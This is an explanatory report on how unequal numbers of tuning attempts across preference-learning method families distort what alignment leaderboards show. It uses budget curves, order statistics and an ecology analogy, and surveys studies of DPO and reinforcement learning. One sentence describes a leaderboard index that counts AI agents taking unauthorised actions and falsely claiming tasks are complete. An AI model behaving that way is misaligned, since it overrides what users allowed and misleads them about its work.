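# How uneven effort across method families biases what alignment leaderboards show

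## Preference-learning methods and the leaderboards that compare them

Preference learning trains a model on judgements that one response is better than another. Language model developers use it after the main training on text to make answers more useful and less harmful. They can choose among dozens of methods, which fall into a few method families according to their core procedure. Public leaderboards rank the resulting models, and people often read the rankings as evidence about the methods.

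If one family of methods holds eight of the top ten places on a leaderboard, it may be the better family, or it may just be the one people tried most. A family with two hundred tries has more chances at a lucky or well-tuned result than a family with five, and the leaderboard looks much the same in either case.

A configuration is one method with all its settings fixed, such as the learning rate, regularisation strength and data. An attempt is a configuration that someone has trained and scored, whether or not they published the result. A submission is an attempt whose score appears on a leaderboard. Effort is the number of attempts made within a method family, or the compute and labour devoted to it.

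### How the methods work

Nearly every recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects good answers to a set of prompts and trains the model to predict them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This teaches the model to answer questions, but does not use comparisons between answers. Method comparisons often include SFT as a baseline.

In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the next step is a reward model. This is a second network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a number $r(x,y)$. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits the network so that

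$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response people preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Equal rewards give a probability of one half; a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, discourages the model from drifting far from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model. The algorithms differ mainly in how they decide whether a response did better than expected:

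- REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest, raises or lowers the probability of each response according to how far its reward lies above or below some baseline, for instance the average reward of other responses to the same prompt.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a further network, the critic, to predict the reward, and limits how far any one update can move the model. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, the critic adds both computation and memory.
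- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. The model that best trades reward against the drift penalty has an exact formula: its probability for a response is the reference model's probability, multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solve that formula for the reward and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model. The constant is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that one can compute from the language model's own probabilities. It needs one number for each response, a log-ratio scaled by $\beta$:

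$$h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The DPO loss for a single comparison is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training minimises the average of this loss over all the comparisons in the dataset.

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the model in training, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability. The symbols $x$, $y_w$, $y_l$, $\sigma$ and $\beta$ keep their earlier meanings. The two models are identical at the start of training, so $h_\theta$ is zero for every response and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the preferred response more than towards the rejected one. $h_\theta$ acts as an implicit reward, so a DPO model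 can also serve as a reward model.

Many later methods build on DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one, which pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$ instead of rewarding an ever wider gap. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single responses labelled good or bad, so it needs no pairs. SimPO drops the reference model, averages log-probability over the length of the response and adds a target margin between the preferred and rejected responses. ORPO also drops the reference model, and combines ordinary SFT on the preferred response with a small penalty on the rejected one.

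The boundaries of the DPO family are unclear. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) implemented 51 algorithms in one framework and counted 20 of them as DPO variants. Li included ORPO among the 20 but also classified it as a "hybrid" method. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes ORPO as inspired by DPO rather than derived from it. Counts of attempts per family will therefore depend somewhat on how such methods are classified.

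In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model's weights, whereas rejection sampling, a similar method, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring responses.

### What an attempt costs

Cost matters here because people try cheap things more often. The methods make quite different demands:

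| Method | Networks in use | New responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | the model | none |
| PPO | the model, reference model, reward model, critic | throughout training |
| REINFORCE, GRPO | the model, reward model, usually a reference model | throughout training; a group per prompt for GRPO |
| DPO, IPO, KTO | the model, reference model | none |
| SimPO, ORPO | the model | none |
| Best-of-N | the model, reward model | N for every question, for as long as the model is in use |

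Li gave each SFT or DPO-type job one GPU and each reinforcement-learning job two. The study's roughly 240 runs, on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, took about 235 GPU-hours, or about one GPU-hour per run. A student can afford hundreds of runs at this scale. But in research on how reinforcement learning scales, a single experimental run can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, according to Lambert, which is beyond a student's budget.

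Labour probably matters as much as hardware. DPO fits into ordinary training code and uses a fixed dataset, so there is no need to generate and score responses during training. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO and its relatives for this reason, even though he judges reinforcement learning slightly stronger. If people take that advice, attempts with DPO will outnumber attempts with PPO regardless of which method is better.

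DPO's early history shows the risk of judging a method from a few attempts. The paper appeared in May 2023, but for months no influential model used the method. Zephyr-Beta and other models made it popular that autumn, using the same loss function. According to Lambert, all of these successes depended on a lower learning rate than people had been using. SLiC-HF, an earlier method of the same kind, never caught on, and Lambert does not give a definite reason. It may be a worse method, or it may have lacked a successful model like Zephyr-Beta to popularize it.

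### What one row of a leaderboard records

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight researchers, recruited mostly through one Canadian university, and found that they distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide. How much a ranking can show about methods depends on what its rows represent, and alignment leaderboards come in four kinds.

Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, launched the first reward-model leaderboard with *RewardBench* (2024). Each test item is a prompt with one good and one bad response, and each row of the table shows how often a reward model scores the good one higher. The set has 2,985 prompts, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), and random guessing scores 50%. The rows include both purpose-built reward models and DPO models, which are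 scored on their implicit rewards. PPO has no natural row because it takes a reward model as input and does not produce one.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the harder successor to *RewardBench*, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25% on them. The final score is a plain average over the domains, so the smallest, with 102 prompts, counts as much as the largest, with 495. In the published table, the top three entries are within 0.7 points of each other, and the first is a general-purpose chat model that was only prompted to act as a judge.

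A reward model's high rank on a leaderboard does not guarantee that training with it will produce a good chat model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that, among top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of RLHF training. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their new benchmark tracked best-of-N results well, but that RLHF performance can drop sharply when the reward model and the language model come from different lineages.

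The submission process affects what a leaderboard shows about effort. To add a model to *RewardBench*, contributors post a request with the model's name, according to Ai2's code page. Anyone can also score models privately with the same software, so a developer could test twenty reward models and request a listing for only one. *RewardBench* and *RewardBench 2* both remain in use. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a June paper on AI judges, reports results on each, and Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry for *RewardBench 2* covers 188 models.

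On judge-scored chat leaderboards, a strong language model compares each entrant's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* lists each model's name, win rate and answer length, and warns that the judges may favour longer answers. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* (2026), a software vendor's glossary entry, dates the last update to 27 December 2024. It also notes that an adversarial "null model", which ignores the question, ranks at the top.

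Arena-Hard works the same way with 500 difficult prompts. The copy in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* entry lists 72 models, and the highest-ranked are all from 2024. Klu considers it better maintained than AlpacaEval, which is not well maintained itself.

Arena (called LMArena until January 2026) ranks AI models by human votes. It shows a user two anonymous answers and asks for a vote. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, comparing AI models rather than individual responses, and lists each model's fitted score. Arena is the most active of the leaderboards. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models almost daily through late October. On 8 October, the company added an Alignment Index, which measures failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims of completion in real agent sessions.

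Arena corrects for some biases in its votes. In May 2026 it found that voters in one type of session favoured the answer on the left, and that models gained from following earlier turns by a model from the same company. It added a term to the fit for each bias, but neither term adjusts for the number of versions a developer tried before entering one. One model can also occupy several rows, as Claude Opus 5 has since it entered the text table in July at two reasoning settings. A row often can't be assigned to a single method family, because a modern chat model has usually been trained with several of the methods above, and outsiders may not know which ones were used for a closed model.

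Tables inside method papers are the only comparisons whose rows are methods, such as DPO, PPO and the paper's own new proposal, so they give the most direct evidence about method families. However, each paper uses its own base models, data and tests, as Li complains, so readers cannot compare rows across papers. The tables also stay unchanged after publication, so the results for older methods still reflect whatever settings the authors happened to try.

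### Roadside records

Uneven sampling effort is a familiar problem in ecology. Much of the data on where plants and animals live comes from volunteers and collectors who went to convenient places, often near roads. In a hypothetical example, birdwatchers spend 90 hours within a kilometre of a road and 10 hours farther out. A warbler species is equally common in both zones, and watchers record one bird about every five hours. The database would then hold 18 records from near the road and 2 from farther out, and a map of those records would make the warbler appear to strongly prefer roads.

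The database holds presence-only data, which record where people found the species but not where they looked and failed to find it. Presence-absence data also include the failed searches at known places. For the warbler, even recording the hours spent searching would be enough, because 18 birds in 90 hours is the same rate as 2 birds in 10 hours.

A leaderboard is close to what ecologists call presence-only data, which records where a species was seen but not where people looked and failed to find it. It lists submissions but omits runs that crashed and configurations that scored badly and were never submitted. The comparison is imperfect in at least two ways. A leaderboard row includes a score, while a wildlife record may include little more than a place and a date. Also, a training method may well improve when more people work on it, whereas a species does not become more common because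 more people look for it.

Ecologists have developed corrections for uneven search effort. Some use records of similar species to estimate where people looked, and others use repeat visits to estimate how often a search misses an animal that is there. Machine-learning researchers have also worried about uneven tuning, but the two literatures have little connection, and no published study seems to apply the ecologists' corrections to alignment leaderboards. The applications in later sections are therefore original to this report, and their worked examples use invented numbers.

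## What it means for one method family to be better than another

The claim that DPO is better than reinforcement learning can mean several things. The best DPO model on a leaderboard may outscore every model from reinforcement learning even though a typical DPO run does worse than a typical reinforcement-learning run. "Better" can refer to at least five quantities:

- The best observed score is the highest score that any submission from the family has reached.
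- The average submitted score is the mean over all the family's submissions.
- The score at default settings is what the family's standard method earns when someone runs it with the customary settings and no tuning.
- The expected best after $m$ attempts is the highest score that someone allowed $m$ attempts would reach on average. Plotted against $m$, it gives the family's budget curve.
- The best attainable score is what the best possible configuration would earn, if someone could tune without limit.

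If $S_1, \dots, S_m$ are the scores of $m$ independent attempts with family $f$, the budget curve is

$$V_f(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1, \dots, S_m)\big]$$

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) urged researchers to report this curve instead of a single best result. At $m = 1$, the curve gives the average score over all attempts, which matches the average submitted score only if people submit every attempt.

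Which quantity matters depends on who is comparing the methods. A practitioner who can do ten runs should compare budget curves at $m = 10$. Someone who will run a method once, without tuning, needs the score at default settings. A laboratory with thousands of runs needs the far end of the curve, where the expected best approaches the best attainable score. Theorists also tend to compare best attainable scores, but theoretically and under idealised assumptions. The best observed score suits someone who wants to download a finished model and does not mind how its developers made it. Probably nobody needs the average submitted score, which mixes careful work with first tries.

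It is hard to compare methods fairly at default settings, because the same setting may suit one method better than another. Li gave every method the same learning rate and the same $\beta$ of 0.1. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that variants of DPO performed similarly once they had tuned $\beta$ for each, and that the best $\beta$ could differ considerably between variants.

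### A ranking that changes with the budget

Suppose, with invented numbers, that family A has 20 submissions with a mean score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Family B has only 4, with a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 2. Scores follow a normal distribution, attempts are independent, and people submit every result. The two budget curves are then:

| Attempts allowed | Expected best, family A | Expected best, family B |
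|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| 2 | 52.8 | 53.1 |
| 3 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 54.1 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 55.1 |
| 20 | 59.3 | 55.7 |

B is the better choice for anyone with one or two attempts, and A is better for anyone with three or more. The curves cross without any bias, because A's scores vary more and variation helps when only the best result counts.

The leaderboard, however, compares A after 20 attempts with B after 4. Their best scores should be around 59.3 and 54.1, so A appears to lead by just over 5 points. With 20 attempts each, A would lead by 3.6 points; with four each, A would lead by about 1; with one each, B would lead by 2. The effort bias is the part of the apparent gap that comes from unequal numbers of attempts, and its size depends on how many attempts the reader can make. It is under 2 points for a reader who can make 20 attempts, about 4 points for a reader who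 can make four, and about 7 for a reader who can make only one.

The example cannot supply a best attainable score, because a normal distribution has no upper limit and most leaderboards stop at 100.

Budget curves also cross in real experiments. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random configurations each of a simple logistic regression classifier and a convolutional neural network on a sentiment-classification task. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score for budgets of up to about ten configurations, and the neural network had the higher score beyond that. They then compared three ways of feeding pretrained word representations into a classifier, with training time as the budget. The simplest was best under two hours, a richer but frozen representation was best between roughly six hours and a day, and fine-tuning the richer representation was best at ten days. A comparison at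 a single budget would have shown only one of these three winners.

*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) makes a similar distinction for optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. One optimiser can have the best peak performance, while another gives better results on a small tuning budget because its good settings are easier to find.

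A budget can also buy longer runs instead of more of them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the reward $R_C$ that a run reaches after compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^k}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting reward, $R_{\max}$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $k$ the steepness. The paper found that methods have different ceilings, and that some methods that lead at small compute fall behind at large compute. As an invented example, suppose two methods start at 0.30 with $k = 1$. One has a ceiling of 0.60 and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 0.70 and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 4,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours the low-ceiling method leads by 0.45 to 0.38, but after 16,000 it trails by 0.58 to 0.62. A student testing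 at 1,000 GPU-hours and a large laboratory testing at 16,000 could therefore disagree about which method is better, even if both test competently.

### The best a method could do

If one method can imitate another by a choice of settings, then with unlimited tuning its best score must be at least as good as the other's, so comparing them needs no experiment. Momentum, for instance, becomes plain gradient descent when its momentum setting is zero. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this argument holds for optimisers at realistic tuning budgets. With tens to hundreds of trials per task, the more general optimisers never did worse than their special cases.

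For preference learning, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, wrote down one objective that covers several methods:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The model $\pi$ writes the response $y$, the rival response $y'$ comes from whatever process produced the comparison data, and $p^*$ is the true probability that people prefer $y$. $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function, and the last term is the standard penalty for moving away from the reference model. If $\Psi$ converts the probability to log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this objective has the same optimal model as RLHF and DPO. If $\Psi$ leaves the probability unchanged, the objective is IPO.

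In the theorist's sense, RLHF and DPO tie if the true preferences are known, but a real dataset may have only a few comparisons for each prompt. A response that people prefer 80% of the time will win three comparisons out of three about half the time. When it does, the data show it always winning, and the DPO optimum gives the losing response zero probability, however large $\beta$ is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF partly avoids this in practice because reward models underfit such extreme preferences.

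Changing the assumptions can also break the tie. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which RLHF and ordinary DPO reach equal value, while DPO on freshly generated responses does better than both. These results explain how methods can differ, but a practitioner cannot use them to predict how well a method will perform after ten runs.

### What a leaderboard lets through

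A good result reaches a leaderboard only if someone makes the attempt, the attempt goes well and its maker discloses it. For any score threshold $t$, the expected number of submissions from family $f$ above that threshold is

$$\mathbb{E}[N_f(t)] = p_f(t) \times n_f \times d_f(t)$$

The family's merit, $p_f(t)$, is the chance that one attempt scores above $t$. Its effort, $n_f$, is the number of attempts. The disclosure rate, $d_f(t)$, is the chance that someone submits a result that scored above $t$. The warbler records were likewise a product of how common the bird was, the hours of watching, and the chance that a watcher who saw one recorded it.

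The leaderboard reveals only the product. Suppose people make 200 attempts with one family, 5% of them score above 60, and developers submit 40% of those. That puts four rows above 60. Another family gets 20 attempts, of which 20% score above 60, and developers submit them all. That also makes four rows, although the second family is four times as likely to succeed on any one attempt. (These numbers are invented, like those for A and B.)

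The multiplication applies to counts of good results, not to scores. Still, if attempts are independent, merit at every threshold determines the whole budget curve, so the model and the curve describe the same thing. Estimating the curve from real submissions is a separate problem. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) found that even an unbiased estimator can often pick the worse of two models.

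Differences in what developers disclose can reverse a ranking even without differences in effort. In the A and B example, suppose A's developers submit only results above 50 while B's submit everything. A's average submitted score then rises from 50 to about 54, which puts A ahead of B on the only measure where it had been behind.

Two of the model's simplifications are probably wrong for preference learning. People copy settings that worked for others, so attempts are not independent and merit may rise with effort. Disclosure may also differ by family, since a middling score can justify a paper if it comes from a new method, but usually not if it comes from DPO.

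### Distortions that equal effort would not remove

Effort bias should shrink when the neglected method gets more tuning. Choi and colleagues discuss an example from 2017, when Wilson and colleagues found that the optimiser Adam did worse than plain gradient descent on every deep-learning task they tried. Wilson's group had tuned only the learning rate and its schedule, leaving Adam's other settings at their defaults. One of these, a small constant called $\epsilon$, can need a value many orders of magnitude from the default. When Choi's group tuned all the settings, Adam never did worse than gradient descent.

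Other distortions can produce a similar leaderboard but would survive any number of extra attempts.

Contamination means a model has seen the test questions, or close copies, during training. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) report a possible case in *When Benchmarks are Targets*. They re-ran a multiple-choice test on 11 models after small format changes, such as replacing the answer labels A to D with rare symbols. Yi-6b fell from third place to seventh or eighth under some changes, while the similarly sized Mistral-7b and Llama2-7b moved by no more than two places. The researchers suspect that Yi-6b had overfitted to the benchmark's style, but could not check because its training data are not public.

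Judge bias arises when the scorer favours something other than quality. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained one model with online DPO and another with GRPO, then scored both on Arena-Hard with two different judges. Online DPO scored higher with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but GRPO scored higher with GPT-4o, by 54.3 to 50.4. The 95% intervals do not overlap under either judge, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the reversal. The experiment cannot show which judge, if either, is closer to human opinion.

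In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) audited pooling over unlike tasks in a different field, root-cause analysis for microservice applications. These applications consist of many small programs that call one another, and root-cause analysis tries to find the program behind a failure. They ran 16 methods on 778 failures from 11 subsystems, each an application or a traffic scenario. For every pair of published methods, they compared the average lead with the standard deviation of that lead across subsystems. Of the 15 leads larger than their standard deviation, 14 held on every subsystem, while 6 of the 8 smaller leads reversed on at least one. On one benchmark, a method called RCD beat another called BARO by 13.5 points on average and won three of four scenarios, but lost the high-traffic scenario by 15.4 points.

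Arithmetic partly explains this split. Each benchmark had only three or four subsystems, and with so few, none can lie more than about 1.2 standard deviations (for three) or 1.5 (for four) from the mean, so a lead much larger than its spread cannot reverse on any subsystem. The rule also predicted new results poorly. When Hu and colleagues left out one subsystem and used the others to choose between neighbouring methods, 4 of the 19 choices with a lead above the spread were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 17.

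The audit also found that switching between two versions of one benchmark's input data turned a 31.5-point lead for one method into a 9.6-point deficit on the same failures. Counting attempts would not reveal this problem, and readers could rarely check for others like it, because none of the 21 papers whose releases the auditors could reach supplied case-by-case outputs for every method in its main comparison. RewardBench 2 also averages over different kinds of domains, so its overall ranking is open to the same question.

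### Where one family ends and another begins

Effort per family depends on what counts as a family, and preference-learning methods do not divide neatly into families. Choi and colleagues define an optimiser as its update rule plus the settings left free to tune. By that standard, Adam with $\epsilon$ fixed and Adam with $\epsilon$ tuned are different methods. The definition is strict, but it makes clear which method each attempt is testing.

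General objectives make a case for merging. Tang and colleagues wrote a single loss for a pair of responses, which in the notation of the DPO loss is

$$\ell = f\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $f$ is a convex function. A logistic $f$ gives DPO, a squared one gives IPO (with $\beta$ rescaled), and a hinge function, which is flat once the gap is wide enough, gives the core of SLiC. On this view the three are settings of one method. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) likewise derives eight existing algorithms from one framework. Tang's list also included three functions, among them the exponential, that had no counterpart among existing preference-learning methods. A family that covers every valid $f$ therefore includes members with no recorded attempts at all.

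These variants perform similarly after tuning, which supports treating them as one family. Their different best values of $\beta$ count against it, because we may learn little from ten runs of DPO about where to set $\beta$ for IPO. A shared objective is not enough to define a family, because the objective with $\Psi$ covers RLHF as well as DPO and IPO. Grouping methods by objective alone would put nearly all of them in one family and leave nothing to compare.

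Online DPO is harder to classify because it takes its loss from DPO but its reward model and constant generation of responses from reinforcement learning. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the current model generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest and lowest become the preferred and rejected responses in an ordinary DPO loss. The model then generates new responses for the next step. Li lists online DPO both as a hybrid and as one of the 20 DPO variants. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) shows that online DPO's implied objective approaches that of RLHF as the comparisons come to cover all possible responses.

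Whether offline and online DPO count as one family also matters for scores. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, Lanchantin and colleagues measured a win rate of 53.2% for offline DPO, 83.1% for online DPO and 75.2% for GRPO. The 30-point gap between the two versions of DPO is almost four times the gap between online DPO and GRPO. There is also no obvious place to separate online from offline training. The experiments varied how often the model that writes the responses was updated, from every step (fully online) to never (offline). Updating it every ten steps still gave a win rate of 81.6%.

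The budget curves of offline and online DPO also differ. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applied both to a protein-structure model and limited how many candidate structures each method could have scored. At 100 scorings, the two performed about equally. At 1,000, online DPO reached 0.71 on a structural-similarity scale with a maximum of 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The experiment used a single protein and not a language model, but like the AlpacaEval results, it suggests that offline and online DPO belong in separate families.

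Many submissions also combine several methods. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) notes that even plain DPO normally follows SFT, and every run in Li's comparison started from an instruction-tuned model. If ten submissions each went through SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, counting only the last stage gives GRPO ten attempts and DPO none, while counting both preference-learning stages gives each method ten, for a total of twenty attempts from ten models. Comparing gains from a common starting model is cleaner, but while a controlled study can do this, it is seldom possible on a public leaderboard.

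The way methods are grouped into families can change how uneven the effort looks. Suppose people have made 60 attempts with offline DPO, 15 with IPO, 25 with online DPO and 40 with PPO or GRPO. If we group methods by loss function, the DPO family has 100 attempts and reinforcement learning has 40, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. If we group them by whether the model keeps generating new responses, the methods where it doesn't have 75 attempts and those where it does have 65, so the imbalance almost disappears. Any correction that divides by effort would therefore depend on the grouping.

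Moving a method to a different family moves its scores as well as the effort spent on it. Li also filed ORPO under two headings. It had the highest average of the 20 DPO variants, at 53.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 49.8% for plain DPO. The difference was not statistically significant after Li's correction for multiple comparisons, but moving ORPO to another family would still remove the DPO family's top result.

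Labels on public leaderboards may also be wrong. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash et al., 2024) mentions incorrectly tagged models among the recurring complaints from users of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Anyone counting attempts by family should check a sample of the labels by hand and repeat the count under each plausible grouping to see whether the ranking changes.

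## How the number of attempts changes a family's best score

A family's best score tends to rise with the number of attempts. Suppose a family's scores are independent draws from one distribution, and let $F(x)$ be the chance that a single attempt scores at or below $x$. The highest of $n$ scores is at or below $x$ only if all $n$ of them are, so the probability is $F(x)^n$. If one attempt has a 90% chance of scoring at or below 60, the best of ten has about a 35% chance, and the best of fifty has about a 0.5% chance.

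Differentiating $F(x)^n$ gives the density of the best score, and averaging $x$ over that density gives the expected best:

$$V(n) = n \int x \, F(x)^{n-1} f(x)\, dx$$

where $f$ is the density of a single score. For normally distributed scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this becomes

$$V(n) = \mu + \sigma e_n, \qquad e_n = n \int z \, \Phi(z)^{n-1} \phi(z)\, dz$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal, so $e_n$ depends only on the number of attempts. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general version of the integral, which also covers the second-best score, the third-best and so on. A computer has to evaluate it for most values of $n$. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, lists the expected gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ draws. The normal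 distribution is symmetric, so half of that gap is $e_n$:

| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the family mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Early attempts raise a family's best score the most. Going from one attempt to five adds 1.16 standard deviations, while going from 50 to 100 adds only 0.26. A family with 45 more attempts than its rival therefore has a large advantage if the rival made five attempts, but very little if the rival made 500.

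### A worse family at the top

In an invented example, family C has a mean score of 50 and 50 attempts, while family D has a mean of 52 and 5 attempts. Both have a standard deviation of 4, and people submit every result. C's expected best is 50 + 4 × 2.25, or 59.0, and D's is 52 + 4 × 1.16, or about 56.7.

C leads by 2.3 points only because it had more attempts. D would lead by 2 points at any equal number of attempts, so their budget curves never cross, unlike those of A and B in the earlier example. C would take the top place in about three contests out of four, and would lose the rest when D's best of five was lucky enough. C's expected best score passes that of D's five attempts at around 13 attempts, and D would need around 16 attempts to match C's 50.

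These figures depend on the shape of the distribution as well as its spread. If the scores were spread evenly between a floor and a ceiling, with the same means and standard deviations as before, C's expected best would be 56.7 and D's 56.6. The 45 extra attempts would produce only a near tie, because five attempts already get close to a hard ceiling. Real methods presumably have limits well below a benchmark's maximum score, so the figures based on a normal distribution may overstate what a very long search can achieve. Anyone adjusting a leaderboard to equal numbers of attempts would need to know the spread and shape of each family's scores as well as its number of attempts.

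### Luck and search

A top score can reflect good settings or good luck in the measurement. Every score contains some noise, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions and a judge model may score the same answer differently when run again. Suppose that, of the variance of 16 within each family, 12 comes from real differences between configurations and 4 comes from measurement noise.

The highest-scoring configuration tends to have both good settings and good luck, because its score is the sum of the two. If both are normally distributed, luck's expected share of the top configuration's lead over the family mean equals its share of the variance, which here is 4/16, or a quarter. C's top configuration scored 9 points above the family mean, so about 2.25 of those points are expected to come from luck and 6.75 from better settings.

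Retesting the winners on new questions removes the luck. C's winner would then score about 56.7 on average and D's about 55.5. C's lead would shrink from 2.3 points to 1.3 but would not disappear, because the people working on C searched more settings and found a better one. A retest can therefore confirm that a winning model is good without showing that its family is good.

Two training runs with identical settings can produce different models if they start from different random seeds. The effect of a lucky seed stays in the finished model, so testing on new questions does not remove it. Someone who downloads the model keeps the benefit, but someone who trains again with the same settings does not. In a comparison of methods, seed luck is therefore noise, and only repeated training can reveal it.

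### What tuning is worth within DPO

The example assumed that settings within a family differ by a few points. In an October study, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured these differences directly for DPO by varying two settings, the learning rate and $\beta$.

Their main experiments used five sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight model, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT and then with one pass of DPO over 258,622 comparisons. They used the same nine configurations at every size, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 millionths with $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They added others where a size seemed to need them, which made 70 configurations in all. They repeated the shared nine on a second preference dataset, UltraFeedback, and on three Llama models from Meta. They evaluated every finished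 model on eleven benchmarks, four of them chat tests scored by a judge model and seven static tests of subjects such as science and mathematics. Training and evaluation took 11,849 GPU-hours.

One of the chat tests gives an Elo rating, a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst DPO settings were about 295 points apart, so the best would win an estimated 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT checkpoint, a win rate of about 73%. The worst settings scored below that checkpoint, so someone whose only attempt used them could reasonably have concluded that DPO does harm.

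The 295-point gap between the best and worst configurations overstates what a sensible person would gain by tuning. Some settings in the grid turned out to be very poor, and the gap also includes good luck at the top and bad luck at the bottom. Each configuration was trained with only one seed, so the study cannot separate good settings from lucky runs. Still, the gap is much larger than the differences that often decide a leaderboard position.

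If good settings carried over from one model to another, later users could skip most of the search. Mahadik and colleagues tested this by applying the best configuration for one model to another. They measured the loss as regret, which is 0 if the transferred configuration is the best of the nine shared configurations on the new model and 1 if it is the worst. On a score combining all eleven benchmarks, moving from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters gave a regret of 0, but moving from 1.7 to 4 billion gave 0.997. A larger jump, from 0.6 to 8 billion, gave only 0.287. Regret also depended on the direction of the move. It was 0.784 from 4 to 14 billion parameters but 0.251 from 14 to 4 billion.

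Good settings did not reliably carry over between model families either, even at similar sizes. The rankings of the nine configurations agreed fairly well between the smallest Qwen3 and Llama models, with a correlation of 0.67. Between the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the correlation was −0.67, so settings that ranked high on one tended to rank low on the other.

Changing the dataset was just as disruptive for the larger models. On UltraFeedback, the best settings from the first dataset gave zero regret at 0.6 billion parameters, but 0.67 at 4 billion and the maximum of 1.00 at both 8 and 14 billion. Shorter training may explain part of this. UltraFeedback is smaller, so those runs made about 469 updates instead of 2,031, and a shorter run may need a higher learning rate. Every winning setting on UltraFeedback used the highest learning rate in the grid, so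 an even higher rate might have done better.

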